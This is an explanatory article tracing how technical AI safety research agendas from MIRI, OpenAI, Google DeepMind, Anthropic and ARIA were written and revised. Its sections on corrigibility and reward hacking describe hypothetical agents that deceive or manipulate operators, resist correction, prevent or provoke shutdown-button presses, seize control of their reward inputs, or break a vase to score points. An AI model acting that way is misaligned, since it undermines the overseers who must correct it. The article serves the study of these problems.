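# Research agendas for technical AI safety and how they have been revised

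## What a safety research agenda contains

A technical AI safety research agenda is a published plan in which researchers name the problems they think people must solve to make advanced AI safe, explain why those problems matter, and propose ways to work on them. "Technical" covers mathematics, computer science and experiments on AI systems, but not law or diplomacy. Much of the work concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, announced one of the first such plans in December 2014, in the post *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Companies, universities and international conferences have since published many more. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), itself an agenda, includes a section that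 lists related agendas by year.

Researchers deliberately write these agendas before the systems in question exist. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that about 75 percent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. The estimate predates modern AI, so the exact figure means little here, but other agendas share the reasoning. Starting early also means that a plan can rest on a wrong guess about what AI will be like. In the MIRI agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) accepted the risk that their early work "may turn out to be irrelevant". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which researchers have to prepare for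 dangerous capabilities before there is clear evidence of them.

A research agenda differs from a safety policy, which sets rules for people, such as who may release a model or who pays when one causes harm, but some documents cover both. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) describes the priorities behind a 2015 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, which gathered over 8,000 signatures. The paper lists unemployment, autonomous weapons and liability for self-driving cars alongside computer-science problems, such as proving that a program meets its specification, and only the computer-science problems count as a technical agenda.

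Surveys describe work that people are already doing, so they contain no plan that someone could fail to carry out. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is an annual catalogue of about 800 links, and its makers at Arb Research describe one section as "a bottom-up set of things people happen to be doing". The catalogue sorts its material into about 70 "research agendas", but it uses the term more loosely. According to Shallow Review's *Methodology*, similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators" may tie an agenda together. The reviewers call one of their largest entries "leaderless and unselfconscious", so it has no founding text to go back and check.

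A company's risk framework is a procedure for deciding what to do with a particular model. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, staff test whether a model is capable of causing severe harm and, if it is, add security measures and limits on its use. Shah and colleagues treat the framework as how the company carries out its strategy against misuse, and they keep the research plan separate. A company can have a risk framework without publishing a research agenda. Arb Research lists OpenAI's public alignment agenda in 2025 as "None", although OpenAI updated its risk framework that year.

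### Some machine-learning terms

Almost every agenda assumes that advanced AI will come from machine learning, in which a program learns its behavior by adjusting a very large set of numbers to fit examples or feedback, instead of following rules written by programmers.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called an agent acts in an environment one step at a time and receives a numerical reward. Training makes actions that lead to high total reward more likely. The rule that computes the reward is called the reward function. This rule is simple for an Atari game, which already has a score. Tidying an office has no built-in score, and a poorly chosen substitute can reward the wrong behavior. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns reward for an office free of messes and might disable its own vision so that it finds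 none. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) builds an agenda for tasks without a ready-made score, and proposes training a separate reward model on people's feedback and using its output as the reward.

A language model is a neural network, the type of program behind most modern AI, that generates text by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first pretrain the model to predict text from an enormous collection, which teaches it grammar, facts and some ability to reason. They then fine-tune it with a shorter round of training that prepares it for use, for instance as an assistant that follows instructions. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu reported that fine-tuning InstructGPT took less than 2 percent of the computation spent on pretraining GPT-3, plus about 20,000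 hours of human feedback. People preferred InstructGPT to a pretrained model 100 times larger.

A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in writing, called the chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was an early example. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems from January 2025, warns that models may systematically misrepresent their reasoning, even though the chain of thought looks like a record of how they reached their answers.

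### The five parts of an agenda

Most agendas contain the same five parts, though they vary widely in length and tone. The MIRI agenda of 2014 and the "Concrete Problems" paper of 2016 are good examples because they differ in nearly every other way.

Each agenda is based on a picture of the future AI system. Soares and Fallenstein pictured a smarter-than-human agent "embedded within and computed by a complex universe". How to build such an agent was an open question. MIRI gave this as the reason, on its page for the agenda, for working on basic theory, which might be useful whatever the design turned out to be. Amodei and colleagues pictured "a fictional robot whose job is to clean up messes in an office", and pointed to existing trends, including the growing promise of reinforcement learning and the growing autonomy of AI systems. The Google DeepMind agenda describes the system more exactly,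 as one trained by today's general methods that matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, plausibly by 2030.

The failures a research agenda is meant to prevent follow from its picture of AI. Soares and Fallenstein argued that more resources help with nearly any goal, so a very capable agent would by default have incentives to "deceive or manipulate its human operators" and to resist correction. Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from poor design. They thought they could discuss accidents without invoking superintelligence, a subject that easily becomes speculative. Researchers have since changed which failures they consider worth a research program. Shah and colleagues separate misalignment, where an AI system knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend, from mistakes,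 where the system does not know that harm will follow. They leave mistakes out of scope because they think ordinary safety engineering handles them fairly well. If a robot knocked over a vase because nothing in its training marked vases as important, that would probably count as a mistake and be excluded.

The list of problems is the part that people usually remember. MIRI's runs to six topics, beginning with four under the heading "highly reliable agent designs", and the text sets out fourteen technical problems and one philosophical one. Amodei and colleagues offered "five practical research problems" and sorted them by where a design goes wrong:

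- The designer may write down the wrong objective, which leads to harmful side effects or to reward hacking, meaning that the system earns high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.
- The objective may be right but too expensive to check often. This is the problem of scalable oversight.
- The objective may be right and the learning may still go badly, through dangerous exploration or through distributional shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use.

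Proposed methods and experiments vary more than the problems do. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal understanding before any engineering. They compared the task to Claude Shannon's 1950 account of perfect chess play, which no computer could run but which programmers could use to understand what their shortcuts were approximating. In the meantime they recommended "small toy problems", such as finding preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press. Amodei and colleagues ended each of their five problem sections with a passage called "Potential Experiments". For side effects, they suggested having an agent move a block through a simulated room with vases in the way, rearranged each time, to see whether it could learn to avoid breaking them without explicit instruction. Such proposals may not work, and careful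 authors say so. Leike and colleagues warned readers not to mistake theirs for "a plan that, when executed, achieves agent alignment".

The last part of an agenda is a rule for choosing among problems, which shapes everything else in it. MIRI's researchers limited themselves to topics that were "tractable, uncrowded, focused, and unable to be outsourced", meaning that someone could make progress on them at once, few others were studying them, they would help with safe AI in particular, and handing them over to an AI system would be dangerous. Under this rule, Soares and Fallenstein left out program verification, which they called crucial, because an active community already studied it. Russell and colleagues put it first among their computer-science topics. Amodei and colleagues chose problems by whether they were "ready for experimentation today".

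MIRI's fourth criterion excluded work that people could safely leave to machines. Soares and Fallenstein did not count the problem of deceptive systems as such work, since no one should trust a possibly deceptive system to solve it. Eight years later, OpenAI made training AI to do alignment research one of the three pillars of its plan. Its researchers granted that the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous, but went ahead because they considered evaluating such research much easier than producing it. In 2023 the company set up a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever. As the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) explains, the team had four years to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem. Both groups took the danger from advanced AI seriously, but their lists were very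 different because they disagreed about what people could safely delegate.

Some agendas show how their parts depend on one another. Shah and colleagues draw at least one practical consequence from each of their background assumptions. For instance, they assume that general AI capabilities will not leap ahead without a matching increase in computing power and research effort, so researchers can test safety methods on each generation of models and repair them for the next. If that assumption is wrong, this approach fails, but the agenda's advice on securing a model against theft would still apply. Other agendas are less orderly. Anthropic's team called its own list, which combines entries by individual researchers, a "tasting menu".

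### The main agendas and the AI of their time

The table lists the agendas most important to the history, alongside the strongest AI systems at the time. Its last entries are the two editions of the Singapore Consensus, a statement of shared research priorities. The statement came from an international meeting of scientists, companies and government bodies in April 2025, and a second meeting updated it in 2026.

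| Date | Agenda | Authors | Strongest AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | MIRI agenda | Soares and Fallenstein | Image classifiers; programs that learned Atari games |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute priorities | Russell and colleagues | Speech recognition, image classification, machine translation |
| 2016 | Concrete Problems | Amodei and colleagues | AlphaGo |
| 2018 | Reward modeling | Leike and colleagues, DeepMind | AlphaZero (Go and chess); OpenAI Five (Dota 2) |
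| 2021 | Unsolved Problems in ML Safety | Hendrycks and colleagues | GPT-3, Codex |
| 2022 | OpenAI's approach | Leike, Schulman and Wu | InstructGPT, Codex, PaLM |
| 2023 | OpenAI's Superalignment plan | Team under Leike and Sutskever | GPT-4 |
| January 2025 | Recommended directions | Anthropic's Alignment Science team | o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| April 2025 | Google DeepMind's approach | Shah and colleagues | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
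| 2025 | Singapore Consensus | Participants in the first meeting | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 2026 | Singapore Consensus, second edition | More than 100 contributors from 13 countries | Claude Mythos Preview |

The right-hand column changes between 2018 and 2021, when language models replaced game-playing agents. Anyone who wrote a plan before then expected a different kind of machine from the one that was developed. The authors' column changes less. Schulman signed the agendas of 2016, 2021 and 2022, and Leike led or co-wrote those of 2018, 2022 and 2023, so a good part of this history is the same people revising their own plans.

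### What can become of a component

A component is any separable part of an agenda: an assumption, a problem, a proposed method or a proposed experiment. Components of the same agenda often have different outcomes, so asking whether the whole agenda succeeded is unhelpful. Each component can end up with one of five statuses.

- Solved: the question has an accepted answer. Amodei and colleagues suggested testing whether an agent could learn Atari games from a small number of reward signals, and in 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to play them using occasional human judgments.
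- Absorbed: the component has become ordinary practice, often under another name. By 2022 reward modeling was part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI called its main technique for aligning the language models it had released.
- Superseded: a different approach has replaced the component, or its premise about AI turned out false. Soares and Fallenstein expected that designers would need a specially built training set to teach a machine what people value, but language models pick up much of this from ordinary text.
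- Dormant: the component is unresolved and almost nobody works on it. An example is the 2016 idea of penalizing an agent's "empowerment", a measure of how much its possible actions could influence what happens next.
- Live: the component is unresolved and researchers are actively working on it. Scalable oversight, a problem on the 2016 list, was still on Anthropic's list of open problems in 2025.

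These labels take some judgment. A language model may know a great deal about human values without acting on them. The 2014 worry about the training set can therefore be superseded while the problem of getting a model to act on those values is still live. Dormancy is hard to establish from publications alone. The Shallow Review has a "Graveyard" for agendas known to be inactive and a separate list of groups that published nothing that year. For most of these groups, its compilers asked the people involved.

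## Plans built on mathematical theory and proof

The people behind two well-known plans for safe AI doubted that tests alone could justify trusting a very capable system, because testers can try only a small share of the situations it will meet. In 2014, MIRI's researchers wanted a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and choose. In 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposed proofs about particular AI systems and their outputs.

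### MIRI's case for theory first

Soares and Fallenstein started from three challenges: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it, how to specify beneficial goals, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers correct the mistakes that early designs will contain. The second challenge became a separate field that studies how to teach machines what people want. Most of the agenda covers the first, because it offered the most problems that someone could start on right away.

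Soares and Fallenstein cited a 2002 experiment to show why tests were not enough. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by trial and selection, to try to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. The algorithm turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the parts that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein expected a smarter-than-human system to find far stranger solutions, with far worse consequences if its goals were wrong.

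Soares and Fallenstein began their chess analogy with an essay that Edgar Allan Poe wrote in 1836, more than a century before Shannon. Poe discussed a famous chess-playing "machine" and argued that no mere mechanism could play the game. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. He did not know the idea behind Shannon's account, which was to search a tree of possible moves. Soares and Fallenstein thought that researchers in general intelligence, like Poe, still lacked the basic idea they needed. They admitted that engineers have often built things before understanding them, and claimed only that theory should come first where mistakes can kill people.

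Two of the agenda's four selection criteria, focus and the rule against delegating to machines, come partly from the worry that capable AI might arrive before anyone has the tools to use it safely. On focus, the agenda concedes that some readers will see decision theory as general AI research. On delegation, it gives the example of asking a machine to find faster approximations to Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical method for updating beliefs on evidence. Stating that task exactly requires knowing probability theory. Someone who does not know it could only ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are", and could not tell whether the machine had answered the right question.

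### Reasoning from inside the world

The first topic, realistic world-models, begins with a theory that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. A predictor receives a string of bits one at a time and guesses the next one, assuming only that some computer program is producing the string. It considers every possible program and gives a program n bits long a weight of 1/2ⁿ, so that simpler programs count for more. It then discards any program that conflicts with the bits so far and takes a weighted vote of the rest. No computer can carry out this procedure, but apart from a fixed amount of error, it predicts at least as well as any method a computer can carry out.

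Solomonoff's theory of induction specifies exactly which worlds are possible (all the computable ones), which are likelier (the simpler ones), and what counts as success (predicting the next observation). It assumes that the predictor is outside the world and exchanges only bits with it. A real AI system runs on hardware that is part of the world, so it should consider only worlds that contain it. Nobody has a precise rule for picking out those worlds, or for ranking them by simplicity. Solomonoff's predictor is also uncomputable, so none of the computable worlds it considers can contain it. And because the theory doesn't let the world act on the predictor, the predictor cannot represent the possibility that a power cut will end its reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein called the missing theory for predictors inside the world "naturalized induction".

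In 2000, Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's theory to an ideal agent, AIXI, that chooses actions to maximize a reward computed from its inputs. An agent very good at this would probably seize control of its inputs, much as a student might change the grades in the school's computer. To avoid this, designers would have to score the agent on what happens in the world rather than on its inputs. Suppose the goal is to make as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. If the agent's best model of the world turns out to be quantum physics, someone has to specify which parts of that model count as carbon atoms. The agenda calls this problem "ontology identification".

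A further problem, listed under decision theory, is how an agent should choose an action. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If a program plays against an exact copy of itself, the two always make the same move, so the real choice is between both cooperating and both defecting. Standard causal reasoning still recommends defecting, because it treats the copy's move as fixed. To choose correctly, an agent needs to work out what would follow if its own fixed program produced a different output from the one it does produce, and there was no accepted theory of how to do that. It is also unclear how far this reasoning extends, for instance whether it applies to an opponent that makes the same move only 98 percent of the time.

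### Why an agent cannot simply trust its successor

Soares and Fallenstein thought it likely that people would build a generally intelligent system, which would then build or become something smarter. The safety of the final system would depend on how well the first one reasoned about its successor. The first system could not calculate what the successor would do in every situation, because then the successor would be no smarter. It would have to reason about the successor in general terms. They called this kind of reasoning about a smarter agent "Vingean reflection", after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

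The problem can be stated exactly if the agents rely on formal proof. Suppose that a parent takes an action only if it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to switch on a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The parent can prove that the successor will take only actions that T proves safe. To conclude that those actions are safe, it must also prove from T that if T proves an action safe, then the action is safe.

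Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, makes that impossible in any useful way. Under the theorem, for any statement P and any reasonable set of axioms T strong enough for arithmetic, if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T already proves P. So the parent can establish the missing step for a given action only if it can prove directly that the action is safe. It would have to check all of the successor's actions one by one, which it was trying to avoid.

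The theorem follows from a better-known one, Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent set of axioms of this strength can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose that T proves "if T proves P, then P is true".
2. Add to T the new axiom "P is false". From the enlarged set it follows that T does not prove P.
3. But T fails to prove P exactly when adding "P is false" causes no contradiction. The enlarged set has therefore proved its own consistency.
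4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged set must be inconsistent. "P is false" contradicts T, which means that T proves P.

The parent can get around the obstacle by using stronger axioms than its successor. If it adds to T the assumption that everything T proves is true, it can verify a successor that uses plain T. But that successor can verify only something weaker still, so each generation has less reasoning power than the last, when the point was to improve. Soares and Fallenstein reported partial solutions in toy models. They also noted that much of the problem reappeared in early versions that used probability instead of proof.

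Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. Mihály Bárász and colleagues, whose 2014 work the agenda cites, studied programs that read each other's source code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. One such program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. When two copies of it play each other, a proof that both will cooperate would make both cooperate. Löb's theorem implies that such a proof therefore exists, so they cooperate. The program defects against an opponent that always defects, because it cannot prove that the opponent will cooperate.

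### The shutdown button

The third challenge was to build an agent that lets people correct it. An agent that pursues a goal normally has a reason to stop people from changing that goal, because a change would make it less likely to achieve the original one. Soares and Fallenstein considered penalizing deception, but they expected a capable agent to keep resisting in ways that the designers' definition of deception didn't cover. They wanted agents that "reason as if they are incomplete and potentially flawed in dangerous ways", and called this property corrigibility.

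The simplest formal version has a single shutdown button. The agent scores outcomes numerically with one utility function during ordinary work and with another, which rewards shutting down, once someone presses the button. If it expects a score of 100 from working and 10 from shutting down, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If the numbers are reversed, it gains by getting the button pressed, perhaps by frightening someone into pressing it. Stuart Armstrong's proposal, "utility indifference", adds a correction (in the first case, 90 points for shutting down) so that the two scores are always equal and the agent has no reason to interfere. But the agent also has no reason to keep the button working, or to fit one to any machine it builds, and Soares and Fallenstein considered the proposal only a partial solution. Ten years later, Dalrymple and colleagues still listed this line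 of research among ideas that make a system safer without ensuring safe behavior.

### Logical induction

The agenda's clearest success was in logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that someone could in principle work out by thinking. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Every true mathematical statement follows from any other, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of that digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A real reasoner who has not done the calculation should give 7 a probability of about 10 percent.

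*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. As a theorem prover slowly produces results, traders look for mistakes in the prices. A trader is any trading rule that a computer can work out reasonably fast (in "polynomial time"). The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss.

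Several properties follow from this condition. If a statement and its negation together cost 80 cents, a trader can buy both for a sure profit of 20 cents, without knowing what the statement means. If a price swings forever between 40 and 60 cents, another trader can keep buying low and selling high. A logical inductor must eventually stop making both mistakes, so its prices settle down and become consistent with the rules of logic. If no fast method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

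The paper's algorithm alternates between two routines. The first merges a growing collection of traders into a single trading firm and holds each trader to a budget. The second looks for prices at which the firm can make almost no money. Because the orders depend on the prices and the prices on the orders, the algorithm requires orders to change smoothly as prices change, which guarantees that suitable prices exist. This requirement also lets the algorithm handle paradoxical statements such as "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents". If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable.

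Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a computable method, the logical inductor, can have many of the properties that philosophers and mathematicians had been listing separately since 1950. This achieves much of what the 2014 agenda set out as goals for a theory of logical uncertainty. But they wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and described the running time as "abysmal". Most of the good properties appear only in the long run, and no general formula can give the time required, because it would amount to a mechanical test for which statements are provable, and no such test exists. There is also no way to direct a logical inductor to concentrate on one particular question.

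The result eased the problem of trusting a successor but did not remove it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues reported in a shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), that logical inductors come to "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". But this trust is probabilistic and develops over time, whereas a parent has to decide at a given moment whether to switch on a particular successor. Theorists still build on the work, which *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls the "crown jewel" of its field.

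### MIRI changes direction

MIRI had already begun to hedge in 2016, when it announced a second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in a post titled *New paper*. Its staff planned to spend about half their time on this agenda, which was meant for the case in which advanced AI arrived fairly soon and grew out of existing machine learning. Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch set out eight problems. Two of them concern a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and has to decide whether the cat is food. Researchers could train the robot to notice that its training never covered the question and ask, or to use a narrow concept of food that excludes anything unusual.

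Several of the eight problems were similar to ones that Amodei and colleagues had just published in "Concrete Problems". For example, MIRI matched its "informed oversight" with their scalable oversight. MIRI had described its older agenda as starting instead with the least understood long-term problems.

In 2017, Daniel Dewey published a critique of MIRI's work on highly reliable agent designs, the core of its older agenda. Dewey led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, which funded MIRI. Dewey agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying and that a badly designed AI system could be catastrophic, but doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would ever apply to real systems. Dewey knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a working AI system, even though AIXI had existed for years. Few AI researchers had taken up the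 work either. Open Philanthropy asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers, and the reviews were mostly unfavorable.

Dewey thought a mature version of the theory had about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping to build aligned AI if researchers did little else, and about a 10 percent chance given the alternatives. The most promising alternative was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Dewey still wanted the funder to support some of MIRI's work, partly because hardly anyone else would.

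Soares replied that MIRI wanted to understand how a system reasons so that designers would have to guess less. It did not expect each piece of theory to prevent a particular accident. Soares compared the danger to that of a small decision in the early 1970s about how the C programming language stores text, which was still causing security flaws decades later. Soares thought a team with a flawed design would probably notice that something was wrong but might not be able to fix it in time. Soares also noted that Bayes' theorem had proved useful in machine learning even though practical systems only approximate it.

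Dewey made the better guess about what kind of AI was coming. The leading systems of the following years learned from human text and feedback, and nobody derived them from a theory of ideal reasoning. This does not refute Soares, who worried about whether people could correct such systems once they became very capable.

By 2024 at the latest, MIRI no longer divided its time between the two research agendas. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) called it "very unlikely" that alignment researchers would make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Its new top priority, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), was public communication and policy. The staff had become relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time, and the release of ChatGPT had made the public more willing to discuss the danger. MIRI continued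 some technical research, but much less than before, and attributed the reduction to a lack of time. Nobody had shown that the original problems were badly posed, and naturalized induction, the Löbian obstacle and the formal problem of corrigibility remain unresolved. Work on them is probably closer to dormant than active without the full attention of MIRI, their main sponsor.

### Guaranteed safe AI

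Dalrymple and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, built their whole proposal around program verification, which MIRI had left to others. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safety measures within a day. They also compared AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

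A "guaranteed safe" AI system, in their definition, comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification in the model.

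"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible versions of its three components (the world model, the safety specification and the verifier) by how much safety each would provide. The verifier scale runs from 0 to 10, with informal testing at level 1 and automated attempts to trick the system at level 4. At level 9, the verifier gives a firm upper limit on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, so nearly all present safety testing falls short. The specification scale ends at level 7 with a complete statement of everything humans might want in every context, which nobody expects to write soon.

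Under the proposal, developers can build the AI system in any way, even as a neural network that no one understands, provided that the verifier can check the network or its outputs. This also avoids the Löbian obstacle, because no agent has to prove that its own axioms are trustworthy. People instead decide to trust a small proof-checking program, which can be a few hundred lines long. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted AI to do most of the work of finding proofs. They suggested training this AI only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a theorem prover, so that it would learn little about the outside world.

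Proponents argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, in answer to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A proof that covers a thousand steps therefore guarantees only about a 37 percent chance of safety if the error rate is one in a thousand, but 99.9 percent if it is one in a million.

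People are especially hard to model. The paper expresses doubt that any model of human behavior could be both accurate and understandable. It suggests instead listing a range of things people might do and proving the system safe for all of them. This approach is sound, but it can be very restrictive. For example, a car that had to be safe whatever pedestrians did could hardly drive down a street.

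Proponents also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because such a system might plan with an accurate model encoded in a neural network, where no human expert could audit it.

Specifications are also hard to write, because there is no agreed definition of harm and a measurable substitute may stop tracking real harm once a powerful system starts optimizing for it. Dalrymple and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep seeking higher scores. They admit that writing specifications gets harder as systems become more general. One of their examples is translating a program from C into Rust, a newer programming language. The new program must do what the old one did, without certain kinds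 of security flaw, and the world model only has to cover the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Another example is a household robot whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", but they do not say how to write that requirement mathematically.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. Its backers hoped this would persuade the world to use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs against a specification.

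ARIA has since changed much of that plan. It had set aside £18 million for a non-profit to develop specialized AI for the program, but canceled this part in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every recent frontier model had been more capable than expected, so ordinary AI companies would probably soon supply the abilities the program needed. ARIA then dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available had proved false. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, took over as director.

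In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now has two parts. One is an open-source toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents write and check formal models and proofs. The other applies such methods, at first to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funded projects* page shows that work on the mathematics of world models and specifications continues, though several projects have closed. One of the closed projects, Vanessa Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", was probably the closest in spirit to MIRI's old agenda. By December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding call was inviting teams to build critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. A separate group of attackers will test each system. The program is due to end in late 2027.

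The verification tools have survived, but two of the premises behind the plan to put the most powerful AI behind gatekeepers no longer hold. The plan assumed that governments would agree on gatekeepers in time and that companies might hold back the riskiest systems.

### What machine-checked proofs change

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues named the difficulty of proof as a major obstacle, because proving even simple properties of software took scarce experts a great deal of work. Earlier projects had shown that the effort could be worthwhile. In a program run by DARPA, the American defense research agency, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. But the work grew too quickly with the size of the software. In 2026, AI systems wrote machine-checked proofs of mathematical results that experts had failed to prove for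 decades, so the part of the 2024 proposal that looked most laborious is becoming easy. People do not have to trust the AI, or even read the proof, because a small checking program confirms every step.

The other two components have not had the same help. In pure mathematics, the theorem is the specification, and there is no outside world to model. Software is only slightly harder. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could supply a valid proof that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people still have to read and judge.

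World models can fail in the same way. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware, which the proofs did not cover. Even a very good theorem prover cannot deduce from the laws of physics the facts about human cells that determine whether a new molecule is poisonous. AI can help here too, by proposing specifications, criticizing them and finding cases where two candidates conflict. Someone must then decide which candidate is right, and how much risk is acceptable to the people it would affect. ARIA funds research on how to make such decisions fairly, and Ammann lists them among the program's open challenges.

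## The 2016 list of accident problems: side effects and safe exploration

MIRI's researchers and Dalrymple's group both wanted mathematical theory before they would trust a capable system. Amodei and colleagues, six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, instead started from the machine learning of 2016. Critics had complained that the public debate about superintelligent agents was imprecise, and the "Concrete Problems" paper was partly a reply to that debate.

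"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists five problems. Three of them, reward hacking, scalable oversight and distributional shift, became large topics in research on language models. The other two, side effects and safe exploration, were studied most before 2021. In the paper's example, an office-cleaning robot causes a side effect if it knocks over a vase because that makes cleaning faster. It explores unsafely if it tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet to see what happens.

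### Three trends

Amodei and colleagues named three trends that made accidents a more pressing problem: the growing promise of reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments, and greater autonomy in AI systems.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was right to emphasize reinforcement learning, though this wasn't clear at first. Reinforcement learning was only a brief final step in training InstructGPT, but it became central again with reasoning models. These models have already been trained on an enormous amount of text when reinforcement learning begins, whereas a typical agent in 2016 started with random moves and learned from a score.

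Environments did become more complex. A well-known set of safety tests from 2017 used grids of at most 100 squares, while today's agents work in email accounts, calendars and the command lines of real computers.

Autonomy came later than the paper might have led readers to expect. Amodei and colleagues contrasted programs that only make recommendations with programs that directly control something, such as an industrial process. ChatGPT was the first kind. As *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a chatbot can cause harm only through its user, while an agent can cause harm directly. Developers have now built many such agents, mostly to work with software.

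### A vase in numbers

A designer can subtract points when a robot breaks a vase, but nobody can list everything in a room that the robot could damage. Amodei and colleagues hoped for a general penalty on "change to the environment", which they called an impact regularizer, though the hard part was defining change. They expected the penalty to carry over between tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. They also thought that unplanned changes would usually be bad, because people have often arranged their surroundings the way they like them.

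In a simple example, a room has two rows of five squares. A robot starts at the left end of the top row, its goal is at the right end of that row, and a vase stands on the middle square between them. The robot earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. Going straight through the vase takes four steps and scores 6, while going around it takes six steps and scores 4. If there is no penalty for breaking the vase, the robot breaks it to gain 2 points.

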